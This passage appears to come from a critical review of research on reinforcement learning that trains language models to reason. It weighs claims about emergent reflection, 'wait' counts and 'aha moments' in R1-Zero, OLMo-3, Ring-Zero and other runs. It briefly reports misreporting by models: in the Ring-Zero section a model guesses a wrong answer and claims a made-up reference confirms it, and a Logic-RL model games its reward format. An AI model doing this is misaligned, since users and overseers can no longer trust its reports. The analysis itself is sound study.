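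The best-known output from the run is a short passage by an intermediate version of the model. The task was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where *a* is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. A little later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then proposes to re-evaluate everything step by step, returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

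Guo and colleagues present this as the model learning to rethink, and call it an aha moment for both the model and themselves. The model does return to an earlier point, so the passage has the form of backtracking. However, the algebra they print from before the interruption is correct, and they omit the lines between that algebra and the interruption, so readers can't tell what went wrong, if anything did. The new attempt also starts with the same steps as the old one, and the extract ends as the model considers squaring a second time.

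Solving the fourth-degree equation takes a new idea, such as treating it as a quadratic in *a* instead of an equation in *x*. It then splits into a = x² + x + 1 and a = x² − x, and only the first yields a solution of the original problem, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The extract contains no such idea, so it shows the model reconsidering but doesn't show it abandoning a failed method for a new one. R1-Zero also wrote about 5.3 million attempts during training (512 at each of 10,400 steps), so one striking passage is poor evidence of what it usually did.

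### Counting "wait"

Guo and colleagues also counted how often the model used words that signal reflection. They merged suggestions from three people into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose gradually during training to between five and seven times its starting level, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning plays a key role in producing long chains of thought.

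DeepSeek's developers refer to both the "count" and the "frequency" of reflective words, but don't specify whether they mean occurrences per response, per thousand tokens or in some other unit. If a model's responses become six times as long and it uses these words at the same rate, the count per response rises sixfold. A sixfold rise per thousand tokens would mean that the model was using these words at a higher rate. Because R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, length alone might explain the whole increase if the count is per response.

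The list is also imprecise. Most long English texts contain "but" or "however", and "evaluate" is a common instruction in maths. R1-Zero often mixed Chinese with English, so an English list would miss some of its reconsidering.

Guo and colleagues found that the word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and showed large spikes after step 8,000. They call this sudden increase the run's "aha moment" and infer that the model learns different forms of reflection at particular stages.

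But DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, close to the start of these spikes. Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in accuracy and response length at that step to the change. That is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the growth in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". They do not mention the new limit when they interpret the spikes in "wait", and they report nothing that would show whether it contributed to them.

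The new limit could have produced the spikes in at least two ways. Longer responses have room for more words, including "wait". The limit also changed which attempts could earn a reward. Before step 8,200, an attempt failed if the model was still reconsidering when it reached the old limit, and training made everything in that attempt less likely. Afterwards, the model could continue to a correct answer, and training would make the same attempt more likely. Under this second explanation, selection did increase the use of "wait", but only because DeepSeek had raised the limit.

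A third possibility is that "wait" rose late and steeply because any useful behaviour that starts out very rare is expected to rise that way. Its occasional use from step 4,000 fits that pattern. DeepSeek could have tested these explanations by also continuing the run from step 8,200 with the old limit and comparing how often "wait" appeared per thousand tokens. Even a real jump in one word might reflect a change of vocabulary, since a model that used to write "however" before correcting itself might switch to "wait" without correcting itself more often.

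### Attempts to reproduce it

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found no such jump. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey is a knight, then Oliver is a knave. Both halves of his statement are then false, which makes the whole statement true, but a knave cannot say anything true. So Zoey must be a knave and Oliver a knight. Solving these puzzles normally involves dropping an assumption after reaching a contradiction, so they prompt backtracking more directly than most maths problems do.

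The model's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. Its responses grew almost linearly, from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first thousand steps. Words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more common over 1,800 steps. Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning probably involves no sudden aha moment. Their run had a fixed limit of 4,096 tokens, so its smooth growth fits the idea that the new limit caused R1-Zero's spikes. But this is only weak evidence, because the two runs differed in many other ways.

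Xie and colleagues also saw reflection and verification by step 10. Ten small updates are very unlikely to have created these behaviours, so the model must have had them before this training began. Its developer had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions. A base version of the same model produced nearly identical curves for accuracy, length and reward, but those curves don't show whether the base version reflected as often at the start.

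The same report shows that single words are unreliable evidence of better reasoning. Responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher than those without them, while responses containing "recheck" scored lower. Responses with the unhyphenated "reevaluate" also scored lower, but that spelling almost never appeared, so this result comes from very few responses. Xie and colleagues suggest that "recheck" signals that the model is unsure of its answer. If so, the lower scores may only mean that the model uses the word on puzzles it finds hard.

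The reward used by Xie and colleagues also discouraged the model from returning to reasoning after it had answered. The model sometimes did this early in the project, and they classed it as reward hacking. They tightened the format rule so that the reasoning and the answer could each appear only once. The trained model could still revise its reasoning before it answered.

Kuaishou's run is closer to R1-Zero's because it started from a base model, Qwen-2.5-32B, and used a similar prompt with no hints about reflection. Zhang and colleagues searched the responses for phrases that suggest rechecking, hesitation or exploring another method, and found that the share containing at least one rose during training. This is even weaker evidence than DeepSeek's count, because the list includes "but" and "maybe", and a longer response is more likely to contain any given word.

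In their comparison of subjects, training on maths alone led to longer responses and careful checking of steps, which carried over to programming tasks. Training on programming alone improved programming scores, but responses stayed short on both kinds of task and often went straight to the code. Both rewards depended mainly on the final result, with full marks for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. So rewarding results can raise the success rate without producing much visible reconsideration. One possible reason is that a base model's training data contains mostly finished programs, without the abandoned drafts, so there is little backtracking for the reward to strengthen.

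Zhang and colleagues also include a maths solution in which the model works out an answer and then writes a program to verify it. They don't describe any way for the model to run a program during an attempt. If it could not, it would have had to guess the program's output, so the program would not really have checked the answer and would have been much less useful than o3's comparison of two outputs.

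### The same reward on ten base models

SimpleRL-Zoo offers better evidence because Zeng and colleagues applied one simple reward to ten base models and used GPT-4o, rather than keywords, to label behaviours in responses to olympiad problems. The accuracy figures below are averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Accuracy before and after | Labelled behaviours during training |
|---|---|---|
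| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% of responses |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | Verification and listing of cases rose three- to fourfold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | Verification and listing of cases rose three- to fourfold |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | Common from the start, little change |
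| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% → 18.6% | Rare throughout |

The Mistral-Small-24B result is the best evidence in these reports that rewarding correct answers can make checking and backtracking much more common. In one example, the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, and tries another possibility, which is correct.

GPT-4o's instructions encouraged generous labelling, but they were the same before and after training, so they can't explain the rise. Length can't explain it either. If 1% of responses contain a behaviour and it occurs at a constant rate per token, responses would have to become about 69 times as long for half of them to contain it. The base model already solved 78.6% of a set of grade-school word problems, so it wasn't simply failing to understand the prompt.

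A behaviour that started out rare could still have risen this fast, because one plotted as "near 0%" may still have appeared in some attempts. Zeng and colleagues sampled 8,192 attempts per training iteration, so a behaviour that appeared in 1% of them would have given the algorithm about 80 examples each time. At the same rate, R1-Zero's batches of 512 would have contained about five.

The Qwen models were trained with the same reward and problems as Mistral-Small-24B, so the difference in outcome must come mainly from the models themselves. The Qwen models' accuracy rose by about 15 points although their behaviours hardly changed. A large gain therefore doesn't require more frequent checking. However, the labels record only whether a response contains a check, so they would not show whether the checks became better at catching errors.

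Zeng and colleagues also suppressed verification and backtracking by fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality maths solutions before applying reinforcement learning. With 100 steps of fine-tuning, both behaviours reached lower levels than in the run that started from the base model. With 500 steps, verification declined later in the run. The short solutions had presumably taught the model to go straight to the answer, so there was less checking for the reward to reinforce.

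### Ring-Zero

The largest run of this kind came in July 2026, when Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model developed at the Chinese company Ant Group. They call the whole process zero RL, but one of its four stages is imitation.

| Stage | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning | Rewards for correctness and format | 89.1% | 84.2% | 59.3% |
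| Self-distillation | Base model imitates shortened correct attempts | 92.3% | 88.1% | 63.8% |
| Second reinforcement learning | A loss that no longer favours long responses | 93.5% | 92.5% | 72.7% |
| Third reinforcement learning | Low, medium and high settings for length (high shown) | 93.2% | 91.4% | 72.7% |

These are good scores, although Tang and colleagues list a competing model, GPT-5.5, at 98.3% on AIME 2026 and 91.4% on IMOAnswerBench, a harder set of olympiad problems.

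In the first stage, the developers chose a loss that gives long correct responses more weight, and they doubled the length limit every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Responses at this stage were longer partly because of these choices.

Tang and colleagues then used self-distillation. They took the shortest correct attempt at each problem, had the model remove passages it marked as redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. They say this removed repetitive verification steps. Accuracy still rose, so much of that checking probably did little good, though training on selected correct attempts might have raised accuracy by itself. After this step, the model had learned partly by imitating edited examples.

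Tang and colleagues name five behaviours that they say emerged without explicit supervision: human-like asides, structured formatting, self-verification, parallel reasoning and "context anxiety". They give extracts showing each one but do not report how often it occurs or say which training stage the extracts come from. The stage matters because a self-check from the first stage would be evidence about the reward, but one from a later stage might have survived the editing.

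The example of self-verification is a sound one. The problem asks how much liquid a horizontal cylindrical tank, 20 feet long and 8 feet across, holds at a depth of 2 feet. The model integrates to find the cross-section and compares the result with the standard formula for a circular segment. Both give 320π/3 − 80√3 cubic feet, which is correct. (The model introduces the formula with "Looking up similar problems", although it seems only to have recalled it.)

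In parallel reasoning, a model tries several approaches within one response, though it writes them one after another. In Tang and colleagues' example, a bride stands at the entrance of a church while her father draws roses at random from a basket of ten red and ten white. She steps forward for each red rose and back for each white one, and the model must find the probability that she enters the church. The response begins by assuming that she must get ten steps ahead, which would require the first ten roses to be red and has a probability of 1 in 184,756. It ends with 10/11, the probability that she ever gets at least one step ahead of her starting point, which is the natural reading of the problem. The model writes that several approaches and small cases support this answer. Tang and colleagues leave out the steps in between, so the extract does not show when or why the assumption changed.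 If the model noticed its misreading, the missing steps would be better evidence of backtracking than the printed part.

The human-like asides include "brain fart", "wing it" and the heading "Genius Idea". Tang and colleagues suspect these come from internet forums in the pretraining data. That is plausible, and phrases such as "wait" and "aha moment" could easily have the same origin.

### Giving up as a learned behaviour

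Tang and colleagues use the term "context anxiety" for responses in which the model, apparently near its length limit, abandons its reasoning and guesses, which is almost the opposite of persistence. Their example is a question about how many triangles appear in a 10 × 10 grid with one main diagonal drawn. The model starts to count systematically, then writes that this is complicated. It cites the time spent and the problem's ambiguity, guesses 20, and adds that it has found a reference to a similar problem that confirms this answer.

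The answer is wrong. Every triangle in the figure needs one horizontal line, one vertical line and the diagonal. There are 11 lines in each direction, which makes 121 pairs. The 11 pairs that cross on the diagonal form no triangle, so the total is 110. The guess of 20 includes only the halves of the ten small squares that the diagonal cuts. The supposed reference provided no test of the guess.

The reward can explain why training would encourage this, without assuming that the model is anxious. Tang and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and another for a properly formatted response. Suppose that all 16 attempts at a hard problem fail, but 12 reach the length limit while 4 stop in time and give a well-formatted wrong guess. The guesses get 1 point each and the unfinished attempts get 0. After GRPO's normalisation, each guess has an advantage of +1.73 and each unfinished attempt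 has −0.58, the same values as if the guesses had been correct. Training then makes guessing more likely.

So selection can favour giving up as readily as persistence, depending on which earns more reward. It is less clear whether the model is responding to its token limit. The extract mentions time and ambiguity but no such limit, and Tang and colleagues don't report how long these responses were. If the model is responding to the limit, its guesses should cluster just below it and shift when the limit changes.

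Tang and colleagues also conclude that scale makes hand-designed rewards redundant, because their 104-billion-parameter model needed one to reach structured formatting and self-verification and their trillion-parameter model did not. They give no details of the extra reward and no measurements of the behaviours with and without it. More importantly, size may help but can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Small-24B learned to verify its answers from a plain reward for correctness and is less than a quarter the size of their smaller model.

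### What a single run can show

R1-Zero became very good at competition maths, and wrote long attempts in which it reconsidered its work, without first being fine-tuned on example solutions. This single run is enough to prove that this is possible.

It is much harder to establish what caused the behaviour, because many things change together during a run. As training continues, the model becomes more accurate, more of the problems become easy for it, and its responses get longer. The developers may also raise the length limit or switch to harder problems. Training a second copy with a different reward would help, but at R1-Zero's scale each extra copy would cost about $200,000, and developers would need several to measure how much the outcome varies by chance.

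Measuring how common a behaviour is would take far fewer resources. A developer could draw 200 random responses from each of several points in training and have someone label whether each response shows the behaviour, without knowing which point it came from. If about half the responses from one point contained a check, the margin of error for that point would be roughly seven percentage points. These measurements would be much more informative than a few memorable extracts.

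The base model needs the same check, which takes 200 sampled responses and no training. The result matters a lot for R1-Zero because DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote some reflections before reinforcement learning began.

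## What the models did before reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues did not report how often DeepSeek-V3-Base reflected on its work before they trained it on correct answers. DeepSeek had published the base model, so other researchers could check, and they have since examined many other base models too. Most of these models could already do some of what developers described as emerging during reinforcement learning. But a model may be able to correct mistakes without routinely looking for them, so it matters which of the two each study measured.

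### Reflection in DeepSeek's base model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from MATH, using the prompt template from R1-Zero's training. They searched the responses for keywords, cross-checked the results against a language model's labels, and found "a decent amount of self-reflections".

The three printed responses vary in quality. In a word problem about dog walkers, the model backtracks after finding that an equation has no valid solution. It suggests checking for an error and goes back to the conditions of the problem. In a question about Pascal's triangle, it introduces a calculation, writes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking", and starts again with a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. The third response contains "Aha!", but by then the model has already misread the problem,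 pairing the sine of 45° with the sine of 47° instead of 46°. The idea that follows "Aha!" also seems to misapply a triple-angle formula.

These findings seem to conflict with Guo and colleagues' report that "wait" was nearly absent early in R1-Zero's training. The prompt may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues' version of the template ended with the tag that opens the reasoning, whereas R1-Zero had to write that tag itself. Base models can be extremely sensitive to prompts, so even this small change could matter. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 69.0% of the problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, when given only the question, but none when given the R1 template.

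The two studies differ more in what they measured than in how they prompted the models. Liu and colleagues counted any kind of self-reflection, and only one of their three printed examples contains "wait". Guo and colleagues described only the word "wait" as nearly absent. Their model must have used some of the words on their longer list at the start, because they report the later rise as a multiple of the starting level.

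The word "wait" could also have been "nearly absent" and still have appeared thousands of times. If the early model wrote it in one response in 500, each batch of 512 responses would have contained about one example, and the first 4,000 steps about 4,000. At that rate, the word could have been barely visible on a chart scaled to show the later spikes.

Liu and colleagues also ran the finished R1-Zero on the same questions and found that it self-reflected more often than the base model. Both accounts can therefore be true, since the base model already reflected sometimes and did so more often after training.

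### Correcting mistakes on request

Researchers at the company Essential AI tested whether base models can correct mistakes when something prompts them to (*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, 2025). They used 40 checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from OLMo-2, an open family of models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The models had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters.

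The researchers gave each checkpoint a problem and a flawed solution, added the word "Wait,", and let the model continue. In one version, a stronger model had usually introduced the errors by changing a correct solution so that it led to a wrong answer. In the other, the solution was the checkpoint's own, and the researchers used only problems that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong.

In one example, a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint was given a short program that swaps two words and had to find an input that would make it return a given pair. The model first proposed the desired output as the input, which the program would have returned in the wrong order. After the team added "Wait,", the model wrote "I think I got it wrong" and swapped the words, which was correct.

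The team used six sets of problems covering maths, code, logic and general knowledge, which made 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set. The models overcame planted errors at least once in 231 of them and their own errors at least once in 154. "At least once" is a very low bar, since one of the sets with planted errors contains 9,070 maths problems and a single success would have been enough. The lower figure for the models' own errors doesn't show that they are worse at noticing their own mistakes, because that version included only problems the checkpoints had failed to solve.

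The team also found that accuracy on these tests rose with the amount of computation spent on pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 on a logarithmic scale. They counted every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned an error. A stronger checkpoint might ignore the flawed attempt and solve the problem from scratch, so some of this correlation probably reflects growing skill at maths and programming. But they also used a language model to find responses in which the model explicitly recognised a mistake, and these became more common with more pretraining. This increase is better evidence that pretraining improves self-correction, even without reinforcement learning.

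This is still evidence that the model can recover from an error, not that it habitually does, because the researchers supplied the "Wait,". The finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model rarely writes the word without help; a later study counted it only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. In such a model, a reward for correct answers would only have to make the model interrupt itself more often, because the ability to recover from an error is already there.

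### Where "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They sampled answers to MATH-500 problems from 120 models and checkpoints and counted how often the word appeared in any spelling. They considered it nearly absent if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens (0.05 per 1,000).

Their comparison of training routes gives a clear pattern:

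| Training | Models that wrote "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero RL from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already wrote it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

(A reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model wrote on some problem, which developers can use as training text for another model.)

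The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model improved from 10.8% to 91.4%, yet its output contained "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openings that suggest reconsideration, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not replace it.

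The size of these gains is somewhat misleading. Kou and colleagues report that their own training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 16.9% to 76.0%, but Liu and colleagues had got 69.0% from the same base model just by leaving out the template. The 1.5-billion-parameter version rose to 74.4% in Kou and colleagues' run, and Liu and colleagues had got 61.8% from it without any training. The two teams sampled answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but most of the improvement in these two cases could have come from learning to work with the prompt. There is little reason to expect that to require more reflection. The remaining gains, of perhaps 7 and 13 points, are better evidence that a model can improve at maths without learning to write "wait".

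One of the 18 is Mistral-Small-24B, in which Zeng and colleagues had found a steep rise in verification and backtracking. Kou and colleagues found that the same trained model used "wait" less than once per 100,000 tokens. So the model seems to have learned to check its work without picking up the words, such as "wait", that R1-Zero is known for.

The exception among the 18 runs is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as high. Most uses were self-corrections at the start of a sentence, such as noting a discrepancy and re-examining the work. When Kou and colleagues repeated the sampling with different random seeds, the rate fell to about 0.15, still well above their threshold.

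Kou and colleagues suggest that "wait" was latent in this base model. Qwen3's developers had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic data in one stage of pretraining, though it's unclear whether that data included reasoning traces. The same training recipe left "wait" below the threshold in a larger Qwen3 model. But General-Reasoner shows that reinforcement learning can turn an extremely rare expression into a regular one, so "almost never" is a fairer summary than "never".

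### From mid-training to reinforcement learning

OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, provides the most complete history, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. After ordinary pretraining comes mid-training, a late stage of text prediction on selected data. In OLMo-3's case, this data included reasoning traces. The 7-billion-parameter version developed as follows:

| Stage | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
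|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| End of mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After zero RL | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The word "wait" became about a hundred times as common during mid-training, before any reward for correct answers. Its use was conventional from the start, with 88.6% of occurrences opening a sentence. One weakness of the comparison is that the pretraining checkpoint solved almost no problems with this prompt, and a model that isn't really attempting the problems would have little work to reconsider. The traces are still the obvious source of the word, because fine-tuning on such traces had the same effect in 13 of 14 other models. The exception, a model from Nvidia, rarely writes "wait" but often opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps", so models seem to pick up whichever words their traces contain.

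Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to about 12, with a peak of 17 during training. Guo and colleagues reported a similar rise for R1-Zero, but here the model's behavior before reinforcement learning is known. Someone who saw only this last stage could easily conclude that the reward taught the model to say "wait".

Part of the increase looks like a verbal habit. One solution contains the word "wait" 36 times, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1." When sampled less randomly, the trained model wrote it 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, or about once every 13, and 29% of responses reached the length limit. At that rate, some of those responses were probably repeating themselves.

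The increase was also largest on easy problems. Kou and colleagues measured the rate in finished responses on several sets of problems:

| Problems | Base model | After zero RL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 4.62 | 17.10 |
| AMC 2023 (high-school competition) | 5.49 | 9.78 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 5.03 | 7.37 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition) | 5.23 | 7.63 |

If the word mainly marked responses to difficulty, the order should be the other way round. Responses to hard problems may still contain more uses in total because they tend to be longer, but the base model used the word at about the same rate on all four sets. The training seems to have made it a reflex, at least partly. (In a separate test, the word still followed planted errors more often than it followed correct steps.)

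An audit by human experts suggests that real revision increased as well. The experts labelled 60 sentences from the base and trained models without knowing which model had written each one. When the labels were weighted to represent all the sentences, the share that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% in the trained model. Sixty sentences are too few to establish the size of the increase, but its direction agrees with what Liu and colleagues found in R1-Zero.

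Two language models labelled the same sentences, and one model's labels reversed the result. They showed revision falling from 26.0% to 12.9%, because the model had labelled far too much of the base model's text as revision. Many studies rely on such labels and could have the same problem. However, this error wouldn't explain Zeng and colleagues' result for Mistral-Small-24B. Overcounting revision in the base model makes an increase look smaller, and GPT-4o had found almost no revision in Mistral's base model.

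The increase also depends on how developers apply the reward. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for departing from the reference model. The rate of "wait" fell slightly, to 0.81 times its starting level, whereas in the original developers' run it had risen to 1.58 times. Their result with a small penalty was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether the penalty explains the difference. Xiaomi's MiMo, whose base model also writes "wait", showed a moderate rise during zero RL, from 4.95 to 6.62.

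### Planting the word and watching it disappear

Kou and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not use the word "wait", on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with it. The model then wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of training with GRPO, it did not write the word once in more than three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

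Pressure to be brief can't be the whole reason "wait" disappeared from finished responses. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and so received no reward, which would have favoured short responses whatever words they contained. The average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. But "wait" also disappeared from finished responses when Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and when they used only 64 solutions for the fine-tuning, which left far fewer responses hitting the limit.

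They also inserted "Next," in place of "Wait". After reinforcement learning, 12% of the occurrences of "Next," remained, compared with none for "wait". This suggests that the training disfavoured "wait" in particular. But the neutral "Next," also became much less frequent, so much of the decline may have been a general return to how the model wrote before fine-tuning.

The planted word opened sentences in correct solutions, so it probably marked no errors and led to no changes of course. Its removal therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning erases backtracking. Rewarding only correct answers does nothing to preserve such a word, and may remove it if it tends to derail the solution that follows. OLMo-3, by contrast, had learned the word from traces in which it presumably often preceded a real correction. This contrast fits the selection argument fairly well, because the word survived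 only where it could be useful. Testing the argument would require planting real corrections in one copy of a model and empty ones in another, then training both in the same way.

Kou and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their study. They counted uses of the word "wait" rather than instances of a behaviour. The training histories they compared differ in many ways besides whether the data contained the word, and each series of checkpoints comes from a single training run. The reinforcement learning runs used English maths problems and models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for R1-Zero, which is about twenty times as large.

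### Base models that have read other models' reasoning

Zero RL on a base model that was already trained on reasoning traces can't show what a reward would do without them. This problem is growing. OLMo-2's base model writes "wait" 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and OLMo-3's writes it about thirty times as often. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested write it regularly, as does SmolLM3, an open model whose pretraining data included reasoning. Developers often add reasoning traces deliberately because they make later training work better. Text from reasoning models also ends up on the web, so developers may train later models on it unintentionally.

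*DeepSeek-R1* addresses the worry in its supplement. Guo and colleagues say that they did not deliberately add synthetic data to DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data, and that the answers in it by OpenAI's models came from ordinary web pages. They give the model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024. OpenAI announced o1 that September, so if the cutoff is accurate, those answers came from OpenAI's earlier models.

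That rules out one source of worked reasoning, but not all of them. Guo and colleagues write that the base model's training data included "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" in maths and programming text, and that this allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Their account of R1-Zero is closer to their critics' than the talk of an "aha moment" suggests.

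Guo and colleagues also trained a model on a base that predates o1, Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the trained model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, or nearly seven of the 30 problems on an average attempt. Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of the same base solved 7.9%. On AIME 2025, whose problems did not exist when Alibaba released the base model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero solved 18.1% and Alibaba's version solved 4.6%.

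This is good evidence that a reward for correct answers can produce large gains without traces from o1 or its successors. Guo and colleagues also say it shows that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies on its own. But they report only this model's accuracy, not whether it checked its work or backtracked, how often its base model did so, or how long its responses were. We therefore can't tell from this run whether reflection would also develop without those traces.

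The run also complicates DeepSeek's inference that reinforcement learning needs a larger model than the two it tried first. Early in the project, Guo and colleagues used the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Both became repetitive as their responses grew longer, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B, which is as small as the first of these, improved considerably. This suggests that a base model's training data matters as well as its size, though differences in the training recipe might also have contributed.

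Reinforcement learning may have contributed even to reflections that a model inherited from its training data. The traces in OLMo-3's mid-training data presumably came from earlier reasoning models trained partly by reinforcement learning. A habit that reward strengthened in one model can pass to a later model trained on its traces. Studies of only the later model's training will then attribute the habit to the data, even though reinforcement learning helped shape that data.

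### Did training add new abilities?

A related dispute is about which problems a model can solve at all. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, it gives credit for any problem that the model can solve occasionally.

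Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions that the base model could already find.

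Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95%, but the model now uses only one approach and never solves the second problem. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from about 16% to 48%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50%.

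When *k* is large, a model can succeed by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues partly address this by examining the reasoning as well as the answers. They report that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's outputs, can add new patterns of reasoning.

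ProRL (2025) argues instead that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if training runs for long enough. The debate continues with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026).

Tang and colleagues think both sides are partly right. When they tracked Ring-Zero's trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening. In their view, training first activates abilities dormant since pretraining, then makes the model use them consistently.

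The early rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model discovered how to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@1024 is about 10%. If training raises the success rate to one in 500, pass@1024 jumps to 87%, even though the model could already solve the problem. Tang and colleagues were also increasing the length limit during this stage of training, which lets the model solve more problems. They are more cautious when they discuss limitations, writing that reinforcement learning can't supply a mathematical concept or proof technique that was missing from pretraining.

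This dispute can also make base models sound more capable than they are. When a base model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, someone else has to identify the correct attempt, whereas a model that tries a method, sees it fail and moves to another within a single response has to judge its own attempts. Even if the base model could already perform every step, combining them reliably is a substantial change, and the one that matters for persistence.

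### Three meanings of "emergent"

Developers and their critics often talk past each other because a behaviour can "emerge" during training in at least three ways.

The behavior may be **created**, meaning that the trained model produces it but the base model would not under any reasonable prompt. None of the studies here establishes this, and it would be hard to establish because a behavior missing from a sample may still occur rarely. Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in 424,454 tokens from the base model behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 140,000 tokens. General-Reasoner comes closest, but even its base model wrote "wait" once. Mistral-Small-24B's checking and backtracking are another candidate, but Zeng and colleagues put the starting level near zero, not at zero.

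Training may instead **amplify** a behaviour, so that the trained model does more often what the base model already did sometimes. The evidence for this is good. R1-Zero self-reflects more often than its base model, a small check by human experts confirmed the increase in OLMo-3, and Mistral-Small-24B is probably another example. Amplification can make a behaviour hundreds of times as common, so the change can look large to someone watching the training run.

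Or the behavior may be **made reliable**. The base model needs a prompt or many attempts to do it, or often does it badly, while the trained model does it well and at the right time without help. The OLMo-2 checkpoints that could recover from an error after someone wrote "Wait," had the ability that such training would build on. The pass@k results show something similar for whole solutions, but not for checking or backtracking, because accuracy can rise without either becoming more reliable.

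The selection argument and the first of the five tests require only that reinforcement learning amplify a behaviour, because selection works on behaviour that already occurs. Reflection in base models therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean the outcome depends heavily on the base model's training data. The same kind of reward made "wait" more common in OLMo-3, left it nearly absent in Qwen2.5, and removed it from a model that had learned to use it as decoration.

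## Experiments that change the starting model, the reward or the loss

Published training runs differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what caused any particular difference in their results. Researchers have also run controlled experiments that change only the starting model, the reward, or the loss, which is the formula that turns rewards into changes in a model's parameters. Most of these experiments use small models because every comparison needs at least two training runs.

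### Giving a model habits to build on

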